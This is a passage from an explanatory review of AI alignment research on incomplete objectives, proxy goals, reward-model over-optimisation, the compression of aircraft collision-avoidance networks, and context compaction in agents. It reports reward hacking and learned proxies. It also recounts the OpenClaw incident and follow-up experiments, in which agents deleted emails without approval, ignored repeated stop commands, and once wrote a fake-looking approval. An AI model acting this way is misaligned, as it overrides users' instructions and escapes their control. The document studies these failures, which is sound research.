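They define an attribute's sensitivity to predict whether an incomplete objective will do harm. Sensitivity is the utility people gain when one more unit of the resource goes to that attribute. In the example it is $1/x$ for deliveries and $1/y$ for inspections. With 7 hours on deliveries and 3 on inspections, moving a little time from inspections to deliveries loses people more than twice as much utility as it gains them. If the sensitivity of every attribute falls towards zero as the attribute grows, and some further technical conditions hold, the first of the two requirements is met.

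Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. People care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the attributes start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, giving a utility of 18, and none can fall below zero. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, so utility falls to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that people eventually ended up worse off than at the start whichever two attributes the system maximised.

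A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) summarised its theorem as roughly that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if the space of outcomes contains an arbitrarily bad region. The theorem establishes a direction of change, but the size of the harm depends on how far the things neglected by the objective can fall. The NeurIPS meta-review also records a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings.

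A short objective is less dangerous if people can rewrite it. When the hours reached 7 and 3, the designers could switch the objective to inspections and stop the software at 5 and 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a series of such changes can keep improving the outcome, provided that each new objective names the attributes with the highest sensitivity, that the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the objective, and that it never destroys resources needlessly. Without the last condition, the robot might sacrifice a great deal of an unnamed attribute for a tiny gain in a named one, and people would get the best guarantee by switching it off at once.

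### An objective the agent cannot hold

The scheduling software could have represented inspections if someone had mentioned them, so a larger program would not have helped. An agent can also have too few parameters to represent what its designers want, and a more careful specification would not help if they have already specified everything they care about.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains why training might produce an agent that pursues a simple proxy for the intended objective. It considers a neural network that searches for actions that score highly on an objective stored inside it. Training selects networks by their results, so it may keep any internal objective that works well during training. For example, a cleaning robot may come to maximise the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. It will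 clean floors well, but it may also vacuum up the soil from a potted plant.

A network that cannot represent the intended objective can only approximate it. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a network may learn a proxy even when it could represent the intended objective. Many objectives fit the training data, and some are probably simpler to describe than the intended one. A proxy also takes less computation to pursue. For example, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans evolved an aversion to pain, which a child can act on immediately. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of having children twenty years later.

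The order in which a network learns may also favour proxies. Information about how a proxy relates to the intended objective is of little use to a network until it has learned how its actions affect the proxy. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect the network to become good at pursuing proxies first and perhaps become aligned later.

Designers could try to rule out each proxy with a training situation where it gives bad results. If training always favoured the shortest description, they would have to rule out every shorter objective that fits the data. There are about a million descriptions shorter than 20 bits and about a billion shorter than 30 bits, so the task becomes exponentially harder as the intended objective becomes more complex.

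Hubinger and colleagues argue that a larger network is more likely to be able to represent the intended objective, but also more likely to contain an internal search. Limiting computing time makes internal search less likely, but favours proxy objectives in the networks that search anyway.

The proposed link between capacity and proxies is still a hypothesis. To test it directly, researchers would have to read the objective inside a network and compare it across networks of different sizes. The closest evidence comes from language models trained on human preferences.

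### The size of a learned reward model

Developers seldom write a language model's objective by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If they train it too much, the scores keep rising while the quality of the answers falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

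Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how overoptimisation depends on the reward model's size. Human labels are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked how the large one scored its outputs.

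They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Write $d$ for the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The true score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

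Here $\alpha$ reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the reward model's flaws reduce that benefit. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d=2$, which takes about 150 samples, and returns to its starting level at $d=4$. Halving $\beta$ would double both the height of the peak and the value of $d$ at which it occurs.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models gave better true scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the reward model's size, so a larger reward model helped almost entirely by lowering $\beta$. The size of the language model made little difference to over-optimisation.

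Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so adding parameters didn't make up for missing data. However, the researchers note that other internal findings at OpenAI conflicted on whether larger models need fewer comparisons to pass this threshold.

Random noise in the reward model can't fully explain these results. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a higher score then still raises quality, on average by half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so the small reward models must have had other kinds of errors, such as overrating certain unusual answers.

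These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, with a reward model as the judge. Later work used methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward for an answer is implicit and depends on how much more likely training has made that answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) used three such methods to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

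The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these results well. The smallest model showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. The largest was less prone to it and, with one of the methods, showed little or none. Because the reward is implicit in the language model, a smaller model has both a coarser objective and less skill at writing summaries. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

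Rafailov and colleagues also checked how well the length of a summary alone predicted its implicit reward. Length explained much more of the reward in the smallest model than in the other two, and more when training kept a model close to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues hypothesise that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' argument, but a correlation with length falls well short of showing that a model has an internal objective of writing long summaries, and the result comes from only three model sizes.

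### Why a low average error is not enough

A more accurate reward may not produce a better policy. Rafailov and colleagues found that among models of the same size, the accuracy of a model's implicit reward on held-out comparisons had no discernible relationship with the quality of its summaries.

A reward model with a small average error can still lead an agent to behave badly, because developers measure the error on one set of situations and the agent then seeks out others. Suppose a cart's best ordinary route is worth 1 point and a shortcut through a busy kitchen is worth −5. The reward model scores every ordinary route correctly but gives the shortcut +2, an error of 7 points. If the shortcut makes up one in 10,000 trips in the data, the average error is 0.0007 points. A cart that maximises the learned reward takes the shortcut on every trip, and each trip is worth 6 points less than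 the best route.

For a single choice like this, the loss has a simple limit. If the average error is $e$ and every option makes up at least a fraction $p$ of the data, then

$$\text{loss}\le\frac{e}{p}$$

The agent picks a worse option only if the reward model's errors on that option and on the best one add up to at least the true difference in reward between them. Each error has a weight of at least $p$ in the average error $e$, so the two errors together, and therefore the loss, cannot exceed $e/p$. In the kitchen example, this limit is 0.0007/0.0001 = 7 points. With a million possible routes, at least one makes up no more than a millionth of the data, so $p$ is at most a millionth, and the formula guarantees a loss below 1 point only if the average error is below a millionth of a point.

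Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that a sufficiently low average error guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed error, some realistic datasets allow a very bad one. They also showed that similar problems remain when developers penalise the policy for moving away from its original behaviour, as is common in RLHF.

A richer model can also lower the average loss while doing worse in particular situations. In a simulation in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), one policy learned separately in each situation whether people rewarded a task. After 20,000 rounds, its average loss was about one-fifteenth that of the best fixed linear policy. People never rewarded the task in 60 of the situations, yet in 20 of these the learned policy still did the task more often than the best linear policy. It had encountered each situation only about 140 times, and it probably did worse in those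 20 because it couldn't apply what it learned in one situation to others.

One remedy is to collect feedback on the behaviour that optimisation leads to. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a flawed reward and has people compare a trusted policy with the policy that is best under the current reward. In the kitchen example, they would see the shortcut as soon as the cart's policy began to use it. The paper proves a limit on the total loss similar to the limits for earlier methods. The proof assumes that both policies could still be optimal given the feedback so far, and that comparing them is nearly as informative as any other comparison. In practice, training may still fail to find the best policy under the repaired reward.

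Even a reward that fits people's judgements as closely as possible can lead to a bad policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a three-state example. If the agent is the cart, it earns 0 points while it waits in the hall, loses 1 point for each step it queues at the lift, and earns $M$ points when it delivers a parcel upstairs, after which it returns to the hall. Each attempt to get from the hall to the lift succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$. With $M=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the best policy earns 2.25 points per step on average.

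Suppose people judge each state by where it leads. They rate the lift above the hall because the cart is closer to a delivery at the lift. A reward model trained on these comparisons learns that being at the lift is good in itself. Delivering has the highest learned reward, but it sends the cart back to the hall, which has the lowest. So the cart does best under the learned reward by queueing forever, even though it actually loses 1 point per step. In this example, neither more data nor a larger reward model would help, because the learned reward already matches the judgements exactly.

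### Limits on telling an agent what people want

Several researchers have tried to prove that no amount of engineering can fully convey what people want, but their theorems apply to narrower situations than their conclusions suggest.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats a person as a communication channel with two stages. The person first forms a judgement about what they want and then expresses it, and each stage can carry only so much information. Let $C$ be the average capacity of the narrower stage. If the person might want any of $K$ equally likely things and any wrong guess counts as an error of 1, then

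$$\text{average error}\ge1-\frac{C+\log2}{\log K}$$

With 1,024 possibilities and 3 bits per message, the error rate is at least 1 − 4/10 = 60%. The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result on how often someone with too little information must guess wrong. The general version also covers partial errors, as long as any action that suits one possible goal is clearly wrong for the others.

The number of training examples doesn't appear in this formula, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot overcome the limit. This is because each message in the model concerns a newly drawn want, and the agent has to act on that one message. If the person wanted the same thing throughout, four different 3-bit answers could together carry up to 12 bits, and the formula would no longer rule out a perfect guess. The limit would return if the answers repeated each other or shared the same mistake.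 The theorem therefore describes a single request better than it describes stable values that people reveal over many conversations.

Cao pairs this minimum with an upper bound on the error that depends on the same capacity. The two apply to the same quantity only if the training data come from the same artificial set of wants and the training loss matches the true loss. Written in terms of capacity, the upper bound includes the term $\sqrt{C/2}$, with $C$ in nats. At 3 bits (about 2.08 nats), this term already exceeds 1, the largest possible error, so the bound provides no information.

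Cao also suggests that once an agent has extracted all the useful information from its feedback, further training fits the quirks of the people who gave the feedback, which could explain sycophancy and reward hacking. The theorem allows for this explanation but doesn't imply it. An agent could also flatter people because their feedback rewards flattery, regardless of the channel's capacity.

Aran Nayebi has proved lower bounds for a different problem. In his model, $N$ agents, some of them human, exchange messages until they approximately agree about $M$ objectives. In the worst case, the number of bits they need grows at least in proportion to

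$$M N^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the disagreement they tolerate. This holds even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Going from 10 objectives to 1,000 multiplies the minimum by 100.

Under further assumptions about how the agents communicate, the effort needed to reach agreement also grows in proportion to $D$, the number of states that the objectives might depend on. An environment described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states. The effort can grow exponentially with $D$ when agents with limited computing power learn by sampling and must agree about rare events. Nayebi infers that nobody can align an agent with all human values, and that some reward hacking is inevitable in large environments.

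These results describe the worst case, in which objectives share little structure. If a few principles settle most questions, people can convey those instead. Nayebi recommends choosing a small set of values and concentrating on the situations where safety is at stake. The bounds also count bits but don't measure how hard they are to get. A language model may learn much of what people value from its training text, which leaves people less to explain afterwards.

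Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, studies two agents with different amounts of memory. Each agent merges any histories of observations that its memory cannot tell apart. In one small simulated environment, an agent with 16 memory states distinguished 781 classes of history, while an agent with one distinguished 289. If the larger agent wants the smaller one to understand its intentions, it has to send enough information to make up the difference. When all classes are equally common, this is

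$$\log_2 781-\log_2 289\approx1.43\text{ bits per step}$$

The proof relies mainly on a counting argument. If the smaller agent merges three situations that call for different intentions, and a message can take only two values, then two of those situations will still look the same to it. Some error must therefore remain whenever such a merged group occurs with positive probability. The proof assumes that both agents draw on the same history and that the smaller agent's classes are unions of the larger agent's.

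Nixon's proof that errors shrink rapidly above the threshold assumes that successive situations are independent and that the receiver's actions don't affect what the sender sees. The experiments covered eight small environments, mostly with agents acting at random. When agents followed more structured policies, the required rate was up to 19 times lower than the counting formula gives, because some classes were much more common than others.

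Nixon applies the result to RLHF, where a person's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit. Nixon calls this application qualitative because nobody yet knows how to count the classes that a person or a large language model distinguishes. The theorem also doesn't match the direction of communication in RLHF. In the theorem the agent with more memory sends the messages, so it describes an AI system explaining its intentions to a person, whereas in RLHF the person sends them. If the AI system already makes every distinction the person makes, the counting argument sets no minimum on what the person must send.

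## What happened when an aircraft collision-avoidance policy was compressed?

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that detect a possible mid-air collision and advise a manoeuvre. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, is an unusually clear example of policy compression. Engineers computed the full policy, found that it was too large for the onboard computers, and trained much smaller neural networks to imitate it. In this section, capacity means storage, measured in bytes or parameters.

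### The original table

Once a second, ACAS Xu chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The choice depends on seven variables: the distance, bearing and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder), the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Engineers divided these variables into a grid of 120 million situations. They calculated a score, the $Q(s,a)$ of earlier sections, for every advisory in each situation, with penalties for near collisions and needless alerts. In flight, the system looks up the nearest grid point and picks the advisory with the highest score.

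The full table of scores took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers removed grid points where the scores changed smoothly, which made the table 180 times smaller, but it was still over 2 GB. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that this is too large for certified avionics, where a table under 120 MB would fit. Newer hardware could hold the larger table, but certifying that hardware is slow and expensive.

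The table was therefore a compressed policy before anyone trained a network on it. It is optimal only for the flight model used to calculate it, so it is a reference policy that may differ from the ideal one.

### Forty-five small networks

Julian and colleagues first tried decision trees. Trees of up to 100 MB gave a different advisory than the table did in more than 6% of situations. A single 2.4 MB neural network differed in only 2%, but took 50 times as long to run. They finally trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Together they take up about a thousandth of the table's space and run slightly faster than it does.

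The average error in the scores, which standard training minimises, is a poor measure of distortion here. Even a tiny error can change the advice when two advisories are nearly tied, and a large error may not affect it when they are far apart. Julian and colleagues therefore gave extra weight to errors that lowered the best score or raised the others. With the single network, this increased the share of turn advisories that matched the table from 72–74% to 90–94%.

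They then compared the table with the 45 networks in 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise.

| Controller | Near mid-air collisions per 10 million encounters | Probability of an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,472 | 67% |
| First 45 networks | 1,846 | 57% |
| After the first correction | 1,564 | 61% |
| After both corrections | 1,451 | 65% |

The first set of networks had 25% more near collisions than the table. One cause was a penalty in the table for ending an alert while the aircraft were on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty switches on abruptly, and networks of this size represent sudden jumps badly, so the scores were wrong even where the penalty did not apply. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and had the software add it back afterwards.

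The other cause involved adjustments that the system makes to the scores in flight, for example to stop it from ending a strong turn too early. The special training had preserved the table's choices but widened the gap between the best advisory's score and the rest, so the adjustments often no longer changed the advice. Retraining the networks on the adjusted choices largely fixed this.

The final networks had slightly fewer near collisions than the table, though the difference could be due to chance. In one simulated encounter, they alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near collision. Departing from the reference policy can therefore be an improvement.

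### Checking outputs and checking encounters

Simulations can miss rare failures, so researchers also tried to prove that the networks were safe. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a tool that can prove a statement about a network's output for every input in a range, and applied it to the ACAS Xu networks. One such statement is that the network advises a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

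Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call these statements sanity checks. Each concerns one output at one moment, while a collision results from a sequence of advisories and movements. Their example comes from VerticalCAS, a simplified system that advises climbing or descending. Suppose an intruder is just above the aircraft and the system advises a descent, but the pilot reacts three seconds late. The pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb, so the aircraft rises above the intruder. The system then advises a climb, but the pilot may by now be descending. Each advisory makes sense when issued, yet the aircraft may never get clear. A rule against reversing the advice more than once solved the problem.

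Closed-loop verification checks whole encounters by including the motion of the aircraft. Julian and Kochenderfer divided all possible situations into cells. For each cell, they worked out every advisory the networks might give and every cell the aircraft could then reach within a second. Repeating this produces a set of cells that covers every situation that can occur. If the set never includes a near collision, the system is safe.

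They proved this for VerticalCAS and for HorizontalCAS, a simplified relative of ACAS Xu, with limits on how sharply the aircraft could manoeuvre. The VerticalCAS networks passed even though they matched their own table only 94.9% of the time, so a controller can differ from its reference policy fairly often and still be safe. The method overestimates what can happen, so it can prove that a network is safe but not that one is unsafe. The HorizontalCAS proof covers only one pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder.

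### Working backwards from a collision

The 45 ACAS Xu networks cover a wide range of speeds. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) and other studies had examined whole encounters with these networks, but only from small sets of starting positions. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran set out to cover every starting position and speed in the system's operating range.

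The analysis assumes that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions make the task as easy as possible for the networks. A near mid-air collision means the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally after losing vertical separation.

Their search started from the collisions. They divided all possible collision states into about 1.27 million cells by the aircraft's relative position, speeds and heading, the previous advisory, and whether their relative altitude was changing. For each cell, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They then rounded each of those earlier states to the centre of a small box, ran the networks on the rounded states, and kept only the states where the networks would have given the advisory that led to the collision.

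They repeated this second by second. If no earlier states remain, the cell is unreachable. If the earlier states extend back to a point more than 60,760 feet away, where the system is not yet active, they form a complete path from normal flight to a collision.

Such a path might not exist in the real system because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed each one forwards on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft missed each other, they halved the size of the boxes and searched again. They proved that this procedure ends with either a real collision or a proof that the rounded (“quantised”) system is safe.

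It found real collisions in less than a minute. In the most worrying one, a fast intruder approached from behind at 1,100 feet per second (750 miles per hour) while the aircraft flew at 114 feet per second (78 miles per hour). The aircraft was already clear of the intruder's path, and the published starting positions imply that the two would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if both had flown straight. But the system advised a right turn and kept the aircraft turning for 54 seconds, until it was about 250 feet from the intruder.

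Random testing rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran ran 1.5 million random simulations under the same ideal conditions and repeated the batch 100 times. In level flight, a batch contained about 17 unsafe paths on average, or one in 88,000 encounters. When the relative altitude was changing, the average was 0.07, so a single batch had about a 93% chance of containing none.

Nearly all the unsafe paths in the level-flight simulations involved a very fast intruder and a slow aircraft. Every intruder in those paths flew at least 927 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. All speeds and angles were equally likely in the simulations, but they are not in real traffic, so these figures are not accident rates.

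Bak and Tran also proved that the quantised system is safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. That is 680 to 820 miles per hour, faster than airliners cruise, so the proof covers few unmanned aircraft. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision. The proof applies only to the system that rounds its inputs, not to the original networks.

### Did compression cause the collisions?

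Bak and Tran show that the compressed system is unsafe, but not that compression made it unsafe. Testing that would require running the original table from the same starting positions. If the table also led to a collision, the fault would have existed before compression; otherwise, compression would have caused it. A fair comparison would also count encounters in which only the table fails.

Bak and Tran do not report running the table itself. Outside researchers may find it hard to do so. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) reports that the developers could not share the training data for regulatory reasons. Julian and colleagues did compare the table with networks trained to approximate it, but their networks were slightly smaller than the ones Bak and Tran tested, and they compared only averages over noisy encounters. Two controllers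 with almost the same number of near collisions may have them in different encounters.

The table may well have faults of its own. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) notes that earlier work showed that the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe.

In one of the collisions, the system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was slow and the intruder still came within 500 feet. Bak and Tran suggest increasing the range, which would require retraining the networks. However, the limited range does not fully explain the collision, because under their assumptions a steady strong turn in either direction, begun at the same moment, would have kept the two aircraft at least 3,900 feet apart. The networks instead advised mostly weak right turns. The table may have contained the same advice, or the networks may have reproduced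 the table inaccurately.

Another collision gives more direct evidence of a problem with the networks. An intruder was almost directly behind the aircraft when its bearing passed from −180° to 180°, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range. At that moment the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, which Bak and Tran consider the likely cause of the collision. An exact table should have the same scores at both ends, but a network can learn different ones. However, the intruder was also crossing from one side of the aircraft to the other, so the table might have changed its advice there too.

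None of these failures is evidence of misalignment, even when the aircraft turns into the intruder's path, because the designers trained the controller to reproduce scores that penalise collisions.

### Bounding the gap between two networks

Engineers can also measure how far a compressed controller departs from a larger one. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, join a large network and a small one into a single network that runs both on the same input and subtracts their outputs. A verification tool then calculates an upper bound, $\varepsilon$, on the difference for any input in a given range.

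If no score differs by more than $\varepsilon$ between the two networks, the small network gives the same advice whenever the large network's best score leads the second best by more than $2\varepsilon$. When two advisories are nearly tied, the networks may give different advice.

Xiang and Shao compressed 27 of the ACAS Xu networks from six layers of 50 units to two layers of 10. They then checked whether each small network satisfied a safety condition with a margin of at least $\varepsilon$. If it did, the large network must satisfy the condition too. This settled 18 of the 27 cases, usually in under a second, while checking one of the large networks directly took more than eight minutes. In the other nine cases, the margin was too small to show whether the large network was safe. Six of those large networks were safe and three were not.

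This method compares two networks, so it does not measure how far either one departs from the original table. Xiang and Shao also checked a condition on single outputs, not on whole encounters.

### Storing the network's mistakes

Because the table is a finite grid, engineers can find every point on it where a network is wrong. Jia and Rinard proposed rounding each input to the nearest grid point before it reaches the network, so that the network can receive only a limited number of inputs and a computer can test them all. They modified HorizontalCAS to cover several speeds and trained a small network for one part of it. Testing all 860,672 possible inputs took 0.4 seconds.

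A safety net corrects the network's errors. Engineers run the trained network on every grid point and store each input on which it disagrees with the table, along with the table's advisory. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the stored list, the system uses the stored advisory. Otherwise it uses the network. The combined system therefore matches the table at every grid point, however poor the network is, although a worse network requires a longer list. A safety net returns the table's exact advisory, whereas a general fallback switches to a cautious action when something seems wrong.

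In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Network agrees with table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Larger networks did not reliably make fewer mistakes. Beyond about 100 units per layer, the typical error rate stopped falling and results varied more between training runs. With more than five layers, the error rate tended to rise.

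Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB they estimate a full ACAS X table would need, which makes the horizontal system about 860 times smaller and the vertical one about 18 times smaller. But both are simplified systems whose own tables are much smaller than 4 GiB. Julian and Kochenderfer report 40.6 MB for the horizontal system's tables and 1.22 GB for the vertical system's, so the real reductions are roughly eightfold and fivefold.

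Much of that saving comes from discarding the scores. The new networks learn only which advisory is best, and a plain list with one byte for each grid point would hold the same information in about 2 MB for the horizontal system and 36 MB for the vertical one. Both lists would be smaller than the safety nets. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the vertical list, but the horizontal networks alone are already larger than the horizontal list. ACAS Xu also uses the scores to allow for sensor error and to combine its advice when several intruders are nearby, and the best advisory alone does not contain enough information for either.

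A full-scale system would be much harder to compress. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion grid points, compared with 53,792 in each part of their simplified horizontal system. They report their sizes to demonstrate the method, not to estimate sizes for real aircraft. Their horizontal system fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, so it cannot represent most of Bak and Tran's collisions, which involve a slow aircraft and a fast intruder.

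The guarantee of correctness applies only at the grid points. Between them, the system acts as if the aircraft were at the nearest point, where the right advice may be different. In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues built a safety net that covers the space between the points. They divided the situations into boxes, used verification tools to check the network throughout each box, and stored every box where they could not confirm agreement. Their guarantee is stronger, but they obtained it only for aircraft that had already lost vertical separation, at one fixed pair of speeds. Their networks also took up at least 122 MB.

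Both kinds of safety net also reproduce the table's mistakes. If the table turns an aircraft into an intruder's path, so does the safety net, even if it has to override a better manoeuvre from the network. Proving that the aircraft stay apart would still require checking whole encounters. Bak and Tran's backward search should be able to do this, since it only needs to run the controller and works on any controller that rounds its inputs. Any collision it found would come from the table or the rounding, because the safety net removes every compression error at the grid points.

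## Do language-model agents forget safety instructions when their context is compressed?

A language-model agent gets all its information about the current task from its context window, the text it can process at once. If an instruction drops out of the window, the agent acts as if the instruction had never been given. In this section, capacity means context length, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the window can hold.

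### How compaction works

A program called a harness runs the agent. It sends the user's request to the model, which replies with an action, such as a command to list the user's emails. The harness carries out the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The conversation grows with every step, and when it reaches a set length, the harness prompts a language model, often the same one, to summarise it. The harness then replaces the older messages with the summary.

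The summary is usually very short. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compacted conversations of about 100,000 tokens, roughly 80% of a 128,000-token window, into summaries that were 182 times shorter on average. Summaries of 10,000-token conversations were about the same length, so an instruction in a long conversation competes with far more material for the same space.

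Summarisers tend to leave out standing rules because their aim is to keep the task going. In its published standard compaction prompt, the AI company Anthropic asks for a summary that lets the model continue the task and includes the current state, next steps and lessons learned, but it doesn't mention rules. Chen (2026) argues in *Governance Decay* that a rule looks unimportant to a summariser with this aim because it is old and has no bearing on the current step. For example, a ban on emailing people outside the company makes no difference until someone asks for such an email. In rate-distortion terms, the prompt sets a measure of distortion that includes lost progress but not lost rules.

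Compaction can cause state merging, since a session in which the user banned outside emails may produce the same summary as one in which the user didn't.

### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using the open-source agent OpenClaw to manage her email. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) quotes, she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting emails without her approval.

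Her screenshots show that she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing and told it to stop three times in the next three minutes. It kept running commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. She stopped it by running to the computer and killing its processes.

Yue's own explanation is that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction. TechCrunch said in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it could not independently verify what had happened to the inbox. Accounts differ on how much she lost. TechBriefly (2026) reported more than 200 emails, Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported hundreds, and Fortune (2026) reported her entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026)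 records only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

A lost instruction would explain why the agent no longer waited for permission, but not why it carried on after Yue told it to stop. Those messages were new, so compaction of the earlier conversation could not have removed them. The harness may not have passed them to the model while the model was busy, or the model may have ignored them. Yue was also unsure why the agent had been so quick to act. She told another user that she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in its files, but might have missed one.

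### Recreating the incident

Wang and colleagues built a similar situation in which they could read the summaries. They filled a mailbox with 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and asked an agent running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest which emails to delete, but not to act until told to. The agent had a working delete command. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it using the same prompt as OpenClaw. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion.

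In one experiment, 20 runs were compacted and each was continued five times, with a different phrase each time, which gave 100 sessions. No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the sessions. Agents deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary lost the instruction (37%). Each summary was shared by five sessions, so these figures come from only five summaries that kept the instruction and 15 that lost it.

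OpenClaw's prompt includes a heading for the user's constraints and preferences, so a heading alone was not enough to preserve the instruction. In one session, the summary also described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails rather than suggesting deletions, so anyone reading it would conclude that the user wanted them deleted.

### Why restating the rule did not fully work

Wang and colleagues then repeated the 100 continuations from the same summaries, but restated the instruction in the user's first message after compaction. Agents still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one, the agent wrote a statement that resembled the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, the agent asked for confirmation and issued the delete command at the same time and eventually removed eight emails.

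Restating the instruction removed a little over half of the violations. It should have brought the figure back to zero if forgetting were the only problem, so the missing text explains much of the effect but not all of it. The summary may still have described the task as deletion, which would leave the agent with two conflicting accounts of what the user wanted. Compaction also removed the earlier messages in which the agent had listed suggestions without acting on them, and models often continue patterns in their context. The user restated the instruction only once, and tens of thousands of tokens could follow it.

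The experiment cannot distinguish between these causes, and it has no comparison group that continued the same work without compaction. The clean record before compaction comes from only 20 separate runs. If an agent had a 13% chance of deleting something in any long stretch of work, all 20 runs would be clean about 6% of the time.

### What happens when the rule disappears

Chen measured the effect in seven models, using nine short tasks. Each task starts with a rule, such as the ban on outside emails. Ordinary work follows, and then a request that the agent can't carry out without breaking the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks whether the agent's final action has the forbidden effect. Chen ran 1,323 episodes, 27 for each model in each of seven conditions. One condition had no rule, another kept the rule visible, and in a third the harness had compacted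 the rule along with everything else.

| Model | No rule given | Rule visible | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

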